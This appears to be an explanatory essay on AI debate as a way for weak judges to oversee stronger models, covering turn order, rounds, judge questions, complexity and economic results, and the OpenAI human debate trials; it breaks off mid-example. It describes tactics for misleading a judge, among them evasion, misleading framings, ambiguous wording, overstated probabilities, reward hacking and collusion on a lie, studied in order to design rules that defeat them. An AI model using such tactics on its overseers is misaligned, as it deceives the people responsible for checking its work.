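# Turn order, cross-examination and question types in AI debate

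## How an AI debate works and which rules its designer must choose

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for the supervisor to check unaided. Two AI models, the debaters, argue for competing answers to a question before a judge, who is a person or a less capable model. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. Developers can use the verdict to check a single output, or to train the debaters by rewarding the one that wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to keep AI systems in line with human goals even when the systems far surpass the people overseeing them.

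Debate puts the weaker party in charge because there are few alternatives. Much current training relies on human or machine raters who score a model's answers. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can't demonstrate others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but they can recognise when the robot does them well. Irving and colleagues were concerned with tasks where people can do neither, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. One example is the full output of an autonomous AI agent, which even an expert would find very hard to judge directly, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

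Developers have no stronger supervisor to appoint for such work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for developers to have a model of the previous generation judge the next one, and in their experiment a small Gemini model scored a more capable one. This arrangement risks reward hacking, in which the model under training learns to produce more of what the judge wrongly rewards.

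Debate adds a second model, as strong as the first, to find the flaw. The judge then only has to decide whether the alleged flaw is real. If that is still too hard, the first model can attack the objection, and the exchange continues until it reaches a statement small enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can count the score once two champions have finished the game.

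Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which "AI safety via debate" presents as something to test in each setting. If the claim holds, a debater's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth. For a lie to fail, the opponent must be able to find the flaw, which is why designers usually make both debaters copies of the same model. The opponent must also get a turn to show the flaw to the judge, and that depends on the rules of the exchange.

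### The holiday debate, in turn and at once

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped reading here would choose it. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The sensible verdict changes with each statement, so the debate should continue until one debater sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, and gives up.

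The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches of Bali or the Alaskan summer. A debater who leaves that line loses. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was still a good reply to Alaska. A short debate can stand in for a very large tree of possible arguments only if each side always gives its best available reply.

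In this version the debaters take sequential turns, so Bob reads Alice's statement from the same round before he writes his own. The four statements make up two rounds.

Suppose instead that the designer chooses simultaneous turns, so that in each round both debaters write without seeing the other's answer. In round one Alice names Alaska. Bob does not know her choice, so he cannot choose Bali for its advantages over Alaska and needs a place that would hold up against any rival. In round two, after both have read the two names, Alice raises the passport problem. Unless Bob guesses this objection in advance, he cannot bring up the expedited service, so he probably spends the round on the cold in Alaska. If the debate ends here, Bob has no chance to give the judge his answer to the objection. If there is a third and final round, Bob gives his answer while Alice, who has not seen it, defends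 Alaska's climate. If she knows that the expedited service has a backlog, she has no turn left to mention it.

In a debate of *n* rounds with sequential turns, Bob can answer all *n* of Alice's statements, but Alice can answer only the first *n* − 1 of his. With simultaneous turns, each can answer *n* − 1. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, argue that sequential turns give Bob two advantages, an extra chance to attack and a last word that nobody can refute. Simultaneous turns restore balance by removing Bob's extra reply, but they leave both closing statements unanswered.

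### A different practice with the same name

Many papers use the word debate for a group discussion among models. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies in which several models work on the same task, criticise each other's answers and try to agree on one. Most of these systems decide by vote, although some appoint a judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish voting from judged debate. A vote pools the opinions of participants who are all trying to be right, whereas a judged debate has to work even when one debater is trying to mislead a judge, human or model, who is less able than either debater. Evidence that discussion makes a group of models more accurate is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust a weak judge's verdict.

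Designers of group discussions also choose the order in which models write. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) compares a protocol in which models see messages from the current round with one in which they see only messages from earlier rounds.

### The choices

Writing order, meaning which arguments each debater has seen when writing their own, comes first because it constrains the other rules. Irving and colleagues expected that going first or second might matter, and in their image experiment, where the debaters took turns revealing pixels, the rules favoured whoever moved second. They suggested simultaneous statements as a remedy but warned that the resulting game might be noisier or harder for models to learn. They also suggested a points handicap, like the one Go uses to offset the first player's advantage, though it is unclear how a human judge would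 produce scores fine enough for that. A designer can also hold the debate twice with the roles exchanged, which doubles the judge's reading.

Even when debaters write simultaneously, the transcript has to place one argument of each round above the other. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates with both writing orders and printed Alice above Bob every time. This placement matters because many model judges have a position bias, a tendency to favour a side because of its place in the transcript. To address this bias, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had model judges read each debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped the second time.

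That remedy works only when the debaters write at the same time, because neither argument then replies to the other and the designer can swap them without making the text incoherent. With sequential turns, a swap would put Bob's rebuttal above the statement it rebuts. Carro and colleagues therefore left their sequential transcripts as they were and alternated which debater opened. This produces a new debate, in which writing order and reading order have changed together. If the second debater then wins more often, the win count alone cannot show whether the cause was the extra reply or the position on the page. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) later used only simultaneous turns, citing the earlier finding of a bias towards the second speaker.

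Timing can also reveal which debater is defending the wrong answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters, and the one defending the wrong answer often took longer to write, so they showed the judge the two latest speeches only after both had arrived.

The number of rounds limits how far debaters can develop an argument. Khan and colleagues chose three as the fewest that allowed a reasonable exchange, since debaters could criticise their opponent in round two and defend themselves in round three. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue. If a judge has put 80% on the correct answer, one more round must raise that figure to about 83% to make up for the penalty. They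 included the penalty because in an endless debate the debaters could have revealed the entire source text, leaving no information that the judge lacked.

Designers usually cap the length of each argument too. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found in preliminary training runs that a critic without a word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They stopped this with limits of up to 150 words, but concede that a tight limit can keep a critic from explaining a real error properly.

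The designer must also choose who may ask questions. In an interactive debate, the judge may comment or ask questions between rounds, for example to have one debater clarify a point. Michael and colleagues gave the judge a turn in every round and let the debaters see the judge's current probabilities, so both knew which points had failed to persuade. Kenton and colleagues (2024) left out judge questions because Khan and colleagues had found no gain from them. Debaters can also question each other. In cross-examination, a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which does not know what came later. All these questions are distinct from the debated question, which the judge must settle.

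Finally, the designer must decide how debaters get their sides. In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. Experimenters have mostly assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, because they want to know whether a lie can win, and a human or model inclined to honesty might otherwise never attempt one. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also studied open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other argues for the remaining answer. Elasky and colleagues gave the second debater a choice too, with a proposer writing a solution and a critic deciding whether to agree with it. Assigning sides tests resistance to deception more directly, but letting debaters choose is closer to how a developer would use debate in training, where no one knows in advance which side is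 wrong.

### What the judge can see, and what to compare the verdict with

Researchers need debaters that are more capable than the judge, but for years the available models were mostly weaker than people. Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters more knowledge than the judge instead of better reasoning. This is usually done with hidden-text questions, whose answers are in a text that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories because nobody can guess the plot of an unread story from general knowledge. Debaters could quote the story, and the interface marked verbatim quotations so that the judge could rely on them. Khan and colleagues point out that without such marks, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story.

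With a closed question, such as a mathematics problem, the judge and debaters have the same information and differ only in ability. The judge must work out which argument is correct. Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit of debate on hidden-text questions comes from showing the judge evidence rather than from better checking. If they are right, a rule that works well for hidden texts may do little for closed questions.

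The standard measure is judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer, right or wrong. Moral dilemmas like those Carro and colleagues used in 2025 have no agreed correct answer, so of these two measures only the win rate applies. Researchers use other measures when right and wrong answers are unequal in number. If 80% of the proposed solutions were correct, a judge who approved everything would be 80% accurate, so Elasky and colleagues report a score that weighs performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally.

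An accuracy figure means little by itself, so experimenters compare debate with simpler formats. In direct answering, the judge answers without an adviser or a debate, and the difference in accuracy shows how much the debate helped. Carro and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison within each session by asking judges for their answer before and after they read the debate. On hidden-text questions, experimenters can also compare debate with a judge who reads the whole text, whose accuracy gives a rough ceiling.

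In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, a single consultant argues for an answer with no opponent. The answer is correct half of the time, and the judge may question the consultant before deciding. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model argues for falsehoods as readily as for truths. The overall accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the correct answer and when the consultant defends the wrong one. A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing.

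That makes consultancy an easy format to beat, as Kenton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge. Open consultancy is a fairer comparison because the adviser defends the answer it considers correct. In double consultancy, one of the baselines in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two experts argue independently and the judge sees both texts in random order. Of all these formats, double consultancy comes closest to isolating the value of the exchange, because the judge reads two experts, as in a debate, but neither has replied to the other.

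The table lists the formats that researchers have proposed or used. These formats differ in several respects at once, so a gap in judge accuracy between two papers is weak evidence about the effect of any single rule.

| Work | Writing order | Rounds | Judge's questions in debate | Sides | Debated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Alternating statements | Up to a set limit | None | Chosen in the proposal, preset in the image experiment | Any in the proposal; an image hidden from the judge in the experiment |
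| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Simultaneous openings, then in turn | Until the judge stops | A judge's turn every round | Assigned | Hidden-text |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Simultaneous | Three | None, or after each round in the interactive version | Assigned | Mainly hidden-text |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Simultaneous in the main runs, sequential for comparison | Three, with one for comparison | None | Assigned; one debater's choice in open debate | Hidden-text, closed, and questions with images |
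| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Both | Three | None | Both sides in turn when simultaneous; one debater's choice when sequential | Moral and opinion questions |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Solution first, then simultaneous speeches | Two rounds of speeches | None | Proposer defends its own solution; critic agrees or disagrees | Closed: code and logic puzzles |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Sequential | Solution and critique, with an optional rebuttal | None | Solver defends its own solution; critic responds | Closed: mathematics |
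| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Simultaneous | Three | None | Assigned | Little-known science and technology, with no hidden text |

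## Mathematical results on speaking in turn and speaking at once

In a mathematical model, a designer can change only the order in which the debaters write and work out who wins when both argue as well as possible. Complexity theorists have used such models to determine which questions a debate can settle for a judge with little time. Economists have used them to count how often a judge who hears only interested parties decides wrongly.

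### Alternating statements and the class PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm is efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve unaided. NP contains those where an efficient algorithm can check a "yes" when given evidence for it, such as a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

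To link debate to these classes, Irving and colleagues model the judge as an efficient algorithm and give both debaters unlimited computing power. A judge who answers alone can settle the problems in P. If Alice may show the judge one statement, the judge can settle NP problems, where the claim has the form "there exists a statement x that passes the judge's check". If Bob may reply, the claim can take the form "there exists an x such that, for every reply y, x and y together pass the check". Each "there exists" corresponds to a move by Alice, who defends the claim, and each "for every" to a move by Bob, who attacks it.

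Each further statement adds another of these phrases, which logicians call quantifiers, and lets the judge settle a wider class of problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. The judge still makes only one efficient check, at the end, and never looks at arguments the debaters could have made but didn't.

*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) traces the underlying theorem to a 1981 paper by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, who studied two all-powerful players arguing in turn before an efficient referee. Feigenbaum illustrates it with a logical formula in which each variable has a quantifier, either "there exists" or "for every". The defender sets the "there exists" variables to true or false, the attacker sets the "for every" variables, and they move in the order the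 variables appear. The referee then checks whether the formula holds for those values. The formula with its quantifiers is true exactly when the defender can win against any attacker.

Irving and colleagues also use the example of counting primes. In a small version, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to seven. She gives four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob names the upper half, so Alice has to split that as well. She claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob names 12 to 15, and she claims one prime in each remaining pair. Bob names 14 and 15, Alice says that 15 is the prime, and Bob names 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses.

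The judge did a few additions and tested one number. Because each split halves the range, a dispute over the primes below a billion takes only about 30 splits. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob would have had no false half to name. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, because real debaters have limited computing power and make mistakes.

The result holds under many changes to the rules. Feigenbaum describes versions in which one player moves at random, and others in which the referee reads only a fixed number of bits from a transcript of any length, as long as the players encode their moves suitably. But in all of these versions, each player sees everything that has happened before making a move.

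### The same games with simultaneous turns

The claim "for every x in {0, 1} there is a y equal to x" is true because y can be whichever number x is. In a sequential debate, the attacker names x, the defender names the same number as y, and the judge checks that the two match, so the honest defender always wins.

With simultaneous turns, the defender has to guess the attacker's choice. If she favours 0, an attacker who knows this will name 1, so her best plan is to toss a coin, which wins half the time. Her odds get worse with longer strings. If x and y are strings of ten digits, each 0 or 1, and the attacker picks at random, she matches his string in one debate out of 1,024 on average, even though the claim is still true.

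Reversing the quantifiers gives the false claim "there is a y equal to every x in {0, 1}". In a sequential debate the defender must name y first, so the attacker names the other number and the defender always loses. With simultaneous turns the game is identical to the one for the true claim, because both debaters pick a number and the judge checks for a match. The defender of the false claim also wins half the time, so the judge can't tell from the win rate which claim is true.

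In the prime-counting debate, speaking at once helps the liar. If Bob must name a half while Alice is still writing her figures, he doesn't know which half contains the error. He guesses correctly half the time and needs four correct guesses in a row to expose her, so her false count goes undetected in 15 of 16 debates. With 30 splits, Bob's chance of catching her is about one in a billion.

John von Neumann's minmax theorem, a basic result about two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, does not contradict this. The theorem, as stated in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2004), is that the player who moves last has no advantage. But a move in the theorem is a set of probabilities, so the last player may learn that the first will toss a coin but not how it lands, whereas a debater who writes second reads the actual argument.

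Fortnow and colleagues also consider games in which both sides move once, simultaneously, and an efficient judge picks the winner. They show that estimating the defender's best win rate to within a fixed margin is as hard as any problem in a class called S₂P. For a problem in this class, whichever side is right has one statement that beats everything the other side could write. Neither side has such a statement in the game with x and y. Bob faced the same difficulty in the holiday debate, where he had to name a destination that would stand up against any rival. An efficient randomised algorithm with access to a solver for NP problems can solve every problem in S₂P, but few researchers expect such an algorithm to solve every problem in PSPACE.

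Extra rounds remove the difficulty. In round one, both debaters write, but the judge counts only the attacker's statement, x. In round two, both write again, but the judge counts only the defender's statement, y. The defender has read x by then, so she wins every time, as she did with sequential turns. Any sequential debate can be converted into a simultaneous one this way, by having the judge count only one side's statement in each round and alternate between the sides.

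A simultaneous debate that copies a sequential one needs twice as many rounds. A sequential debate of *n* rounds contains 2*n* statements, each written in view of the one before, so the copy needs a round for each. Both debaters write in every round, producing 4*n* statements, and the judge ignores half of them. A polynomial number of rounds stays polynomial when doubled, so simultaneous debate with enough rounds can also settle everything in PSPACE. The doubling still matters to a designer who pays people to judge. The copy also gives one debater an unanswered last word again, which was the reason to avoid sequential turns.

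A designer can instead keep every statement. Three simultaneous rounds, the number Khan and colleagues chose, then produce two parallel lines of argument. In one, Alice opens, Bob attacks and Alice defends, and in the other they swap roles. Each line is three statements long, whereas three sequential rounds produce a single line of six. Simultaneous turns are therefore poorly suited to disputes like the prime count, where the debaters need many replies to reach something the judge can check.

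The value of moving second also depends on how freely a debater can change its story. In Irving and colleagues' six-pixel image experiment, the honest debater won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. When the liar had to name its false label in advance, these rates rose to 90.4% and 87.4%, and the gap shrank from 14.1 to 3.0 percentage points.

### Private questions from the judge

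In all these games the judge stays silent until the end. A judge who asks questions in private can learn far more from a single simultaneous exchange. Complexity theorists study this in refereed games, where an efficient judge exchanges messages with two all-powerful debaters, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". Neither debater sees the judge's messages with the other.

Feige and Kilian determined which problems refereed games can settle in "Making Games Short" (1997), and Kol and Raz summarise the findings in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014). With one round, in which the judge asks each debater a question and each answers, the games settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, they settle exactly those in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, which includes all of PSPACE. *Quantum Interactive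 Proofs with Competing Provers* noted that researchers apparently knew little about games with an intermediate number of rounds.

When the debaters write at the same time and the judge asks nothing, the debate can decide the class of problems that the Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue, lists as *RG(1)*, which lies somewhere between S₂P and PSPACE. Adding one private question to each debater is enough to reach all of PSPACE. Debates with public statements also reach PSPACE, but through a long alternation of replies.

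The questions have to stay secret, though. According to the catalogue's entry *RG*, the power of the many-round game falls from EXP back to PSPACE if the debaters can see the judge's random choices. In the interactive debates that Michael and colleagues ran, both debaters read the judge's comments, so Feige and Kilian's theorem gives no reason to expect the comments to help. The theorem would be more relevant to a design in which the judge questions each debater separately and compares the answers.

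These results also require the judge to favour the right side with probability at least two thirds, whatever the wrong side does. Without that margin, even one simultaneous exchange looks extremely powerful, because Fortnow and colleagues note that computing its exact value is as hard as any problem in EXP. A developer cannot use that power, because win rates estimated from a limited number of debates cannot distinguish 50% from a figure very slightly above it. Feigenbaum also reports a class thought to be larger still, NEXP, for games in which one debater forgets its earlier moves. Cross-examination imitates this condition.

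Kol and Raz worked out how the number of rounds in a debate affects the amount of text exchanged. Their judge wants the output of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, and can assume that one of the two debaters is honest. The circuit's depth *d* is the number of gates on its longest path. With *r* rounds, the debaters and judge must exchange an amount of text proportional to the *r*-th root of *d*, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the circuit's size. For a depth of 10,000, that root is 10,000 with one round, 100 with two and 10 with four, so most of the reduction comes from the first few extra rounds. Kol and Raz had in mind a customer who sends the same computation to two competing cloud services.

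### Two economic models with different answers

The only limit complexity theorists set on statements is polynomial length, but a judge with a few minutes to spare can hear only a fraction of the relevant evidence. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models that situation. In one example, a judge wants to choose whichever of two television channels has the better programmes on most weekdays. An expert has reported which channel is better on each day. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B. Both have read all five reports, but the judge has read none.

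A debater can only present a report that favours its own channel, and cannot misquote it. The judge has time for two reports in total. Each of the five reports can favour either channel, so there are 32 possible weeks, and Glazer and Rubinstein count the weeks in which the judge picks the wrong channel. For each of three formats, they look for the rule the judge could announce in advance that would make this count as low as possible.

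If only Alice speaks, she presents two reports. A judge who accepts any two will be wrong in the ten weeks in which exactly two reports favour her. A better rule requires both days to come from the same group, either Monday to Wednesday or Thursday and Friday. If Alice has at least three good days, two of them must fall in the same group, so she never loses unfairly. She wins unfairly in only four weeks, when her only two good days share a group. No rule for a single speaker produces fewer than four wrong verdicts.

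If both present one report simultaneously, the best possible count is five. One rule that achieves this lets Bob win only if his day is next to Alice's, with Friday counting as next to Monday. Suppose Alice has Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. Thursday always loses, since Bob has the days on either side. Monday loses to Friday and Tuesday loses to Wednesday, so Alice and Bob each have to guess the other's choice, as they did with x and y. Ten weeks lead to this guessing game, and the judge is wrong half the time in each, which gives the count of five.

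If Alice presents a report first and Bob replies, the best count is three. This rule achieves it:

| Alice opens with | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Alice wins unfairly when her only good days are Monday and Tuesday, or Wednesday and Thursday. She loses unfairly when they are Monday, Wednesday and Friday. In the other 29 possible weeks, the judge is right.

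The sequential format does better because the judge can demand a particular reply. If Alice reports on Monday and the judge requires Bob to reply with Tuesday, a reply about Wednesday in effect admits that Tuesday favours Alice, so the judge learns about three days from two reports. With simultaneous turns, Bob doesn't know which report the judge needs from him. People seem to treat replies in a similar way. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to answer a report about Tuesday, 69% preferred Wednesday's report to Thursday's, although both were equally strong evidence.

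A real judge would probably not apply such an odd table. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a debate about five capital cities, two of them in the Far East, where the judge's rule can only distinguish Far Eastern cities from the rest. A sequential debate in which Bob must answer each city with another from the same group gives seven wrong verdicts. Requiring a single speaker to present two cities from the same group gives only four. The advantage of sequential turns can therefore disappear when the judge's rule is simple enough to put into words.

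The model also forbids lying, and Glazer and Rubinstein show what happens without that restriction. If Alice names three days as hers, without proof, and Bob wins if he can produce a report that contradicts one of them, the judge is never wrong, even though the debaters present only one report. AI debate is based on the same principle. This scheme also depends on order. If Bob has to choose his report before he sees Alice's list, an Alice with only two good days can add a false third and escape detection two times in three. The judge would then be wrong in about 9.6 of the 32 weeks on average.

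Li and Norman (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Sequential persuasion*. They find that speaking in sequence can never lead to a more informative equilibrium than speaking at once. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. When the world has only two possible states, speaking in sequence is always less informative than speaking at once, or equally informative.

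The speakers in their model are experts who start out knowing no more than the judge. Each expert designs an investigation, which can be as precise or vague as the expert likes, and the judge sees the result whichever side it helps. Li and Norman give the example of the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which economists for each side analysed the same data with different statistical models and then rebutted each other's reports.

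A small example shows how speaking in turn can reduce disclosure. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of being sound, and a client will approve it if the chance is above 50%. Two consultants both want approval. If they act in turn, the first stays silent, knowing the second will too, and the client approves a project with a 40% chance of being unsound. If they act at once, there is also an equilibrium in which both investigate fully, because each expects the other to reveal everything and so gains nothing by holding back. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, make the general point that full disclosure is possible with simultaneous reports but usually not with sequential ones.

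That equilibrium is fragile, however, because a consultant never does better by investigating than by staying silent, and does worse by investigating if the other consultant stays silent. *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure* (Hu and Sobel, 2019) repeatedly discards strategies with this defect in a related model of experts who choose which facts to reveal. When there are several equilibria, this eliminates the one the decision maker likes best, so speaking simultaneously allows a good outcome but does not make it likely.

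The consultants in this example want the same thing, but debaters normally want opposite verdicts, which changes the result. Suppose Alice wants approval and Bob wants rejection. Alice can guarantee herself a win 60% of the time by commissioning a complete investigation, and Bob can guarantee himself a win 40% of the time in the same way. Since these figures add up to 100%, neither can do better against a competent opponent. If one of them publishes a misleading partial investigation, the other gains by completing it. The truth comes out whether they speak in turn or at once. Li and Norman likewise give a condition under which all the information is revealed, whatever the speaking order.

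Different speaking orders work better in the two models, for different reasons. Sequential turns help Glazer and Rubinstein's judge because the judge can hear only two reports and so must draw conclusions from the choice of reply. With time for three reports, the judge could ask Alice alone to prove her case and would never be wrong. Li and Norman's experts have no such limit. The first expert can put into one investigation everything that would otherwise come out later, and extra turns for anyone else make no difference. Speakers in Glazer and Rubinstein's model can also hide evidence, as when Alice keeps quiet about a bad Tuesday, but Li and Norman's experts can't hide the results of investigations they have commissioned.

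Debates on hidden-text questions are closer to Glazer and Rubinstein's model, because verified quotations can't be false and word limits keep most of the text from the judge. Li and Norman's warning about speaking in turn would apply if both debaters benefited from keeping the judge ignorant. Irving and colleagues saw a similar danger in rewarding both debaters for appearing honest, since they could then agree on the same lie.

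## Trial debates with human experts and the rules they produced

In a mathematical model of debate, the debaters always find the flaw in a false argument and always say exactly what they mean. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people to see whether the honest debater would still win. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the trials and the resulting rules.

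One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. Both debaters understood the subject, but the judge did not. The team aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require an understanding of concepts but little calculation. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. It stays the same because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the meltwater weighs as much as the ice did. The team had also tried hidden-text questions, but settled on physics because it involves concepts unfamiliar to the judge.

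The team originally planned something closer to a controlled experiment. Debaters alternated statements of up to 350 characters, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were to judge the transcripts. The team meant to compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers tended to rush. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

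After that the team gave up the statistical comparisons and focused on fixing the format. They held debates, mostly among themselves, looked for tricks that let the dishonest side win, changed the rules and tried again. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this. The team did not run the same questions under old and new rules with comparable judges, and they give no accuracy figures for either. The trials are good evidence that certain tricks can defeat an attentive judge, but much weaker evidence that the new rules stop those tricks, since the people testing each rule were largely the people who had devised it.

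### What went wrong in free-text debates

Dishonest debaters could often avoid giving a clear answer. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. To avoid answering, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Other dishonest debaters ignored questions or complained that they were too vague. Judges lost track of which objections each side had dealt with, and in many debates both sides ended up repeating the most appealing part of their case.

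Barnes told Filan that better reading comprehension would not be enough to solve this. If two physicists each claim that the other has made a mistake, a layperson cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into. The debaters do know, so the choice should draw on their knowledge. The team therefore divided the debate into rounds. Each round ended with the selection of one disputed point, which became the only subject of the next round. In the original proposal, a debater who strays from the line of argument is supposed to lose, but that depends on the judge noticing. The new format gives debaters much less room to stray.

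The debater who set the framework for the question also had an advantage. Dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking this framework than when they built their own case. The team therefore had both debaters present a constructive case and attack the other's. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had also warned them that attack and defence may not be equally easy, a known problem in competitive policy debate.

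Barnes and colleagues also worried that moving first or last would be an advantage, so they had the debaters write at the same time. They do not report comparing this with having debaters take turns, so the trials provide little evidence about how much turn order matters.

However, their version of simultaneous turns avoids one weakness of the simpler kind. In each round, debaters present their arguments simultaneously and then their objections simultaneously, so they read the opposing case before objecting to it. In the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues, Bob would no longer have to guess which half contains the error.

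### A round under the new rules

At the start of a round, one debater is defending a claim and the other is defending an objection to it. The round then has four steps:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four supporting claims. The argument and the statement it supports must fit into 250 characters, roughly two sentences.
2. Both read the opposing argument and write objections to it, again at the same time. All of a debater's objections together must fit into 250 characters.
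3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. To challenge an objection is to accept that the whole debate may turn on it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The team let the dishonest debater choose which, so that the rules would have to work under unfavourable conditions.

The debate ends when no challenged objection is left or when it reaches a set number of rounds. The judge then decides who won the last round, reading the earlier ones only for context, and that side wins the debate.

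Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that exactly one debater was trying to be truthful and helpful. A judge can then accept whatever both sides agree on, and can decide the debate on clear evidence of a single lie, which is easier than weighing two complicated cases. In real use both debaters might lie, but the team argues that the instruction only has to make honesty the best strategy, and it does so if an honest debater beats every dishonest one more than half the time. They concede that this might not be enough for training, because a model that starts out lying may get no reward for lying a little less, and so may never learn to be honest.

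The researchers were less happy with the rule on concessions. If a debate ended with every objection conceded, the judge was to assume that each objection would probably have succeeded. But a debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to raise any objection with better odds than that, even a weak one. The honest debater may concede it to avoid risking a debate that is going well on one awkward point, and the judge would then wrongly assume that the objection would probably have succeeded.

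By the end of 2020 the rules had grown. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, considered choosing at random which debater would pick the next point, but found that a dishonest debater could then keep raising the same question so that the debate never reached something the judge could understand. Instead, they made debaters give up a small part of their score to pick the next point. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times and regain the points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no flaw to expose and loses the points.

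They also changed the rules for cases where every claim was true but the overall impression was false. The honest debater had nothing to attack in these cases when only single claims could be disputed. Each round now included an extra question that a debater could choose as the next subject: "Given everything in this round, which answer is better?" Judges also no longer had to call a statement simply true or false, which is hard with a sentence like "The King of France is bald".

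Uncertain claims needed a different scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a logarithmic score, like the one Michael and colleagues later gave their judges. With base-2 logarithms, the dishonest debater scores about 0.03 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 7.6 points less when it is false. On average, the dishonest debater scores about 0.12 points less.

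### The same word with two meanings

Narrowing the debate made it harder to dodge a question but easier to exploit an ambiguous word. Debaters can't properly define unfamiliar terms in 250 characters, and a claim loses much of its context when it becomes the subject of a new round. The judge can't simply rule against whoever is unclear, because the honest debater will sometimes be unclear too.

Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion using an ambiguous claim. On one reading the claim is true but irrelevant to the conclusion, and on the other it is relevant but false. If Bob disputes the claim, she defends the true reading, and if he disputes the inference, she switches to the relevant one. This is close to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold position and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

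The problem came up in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. Alice, the dishonest debater, argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

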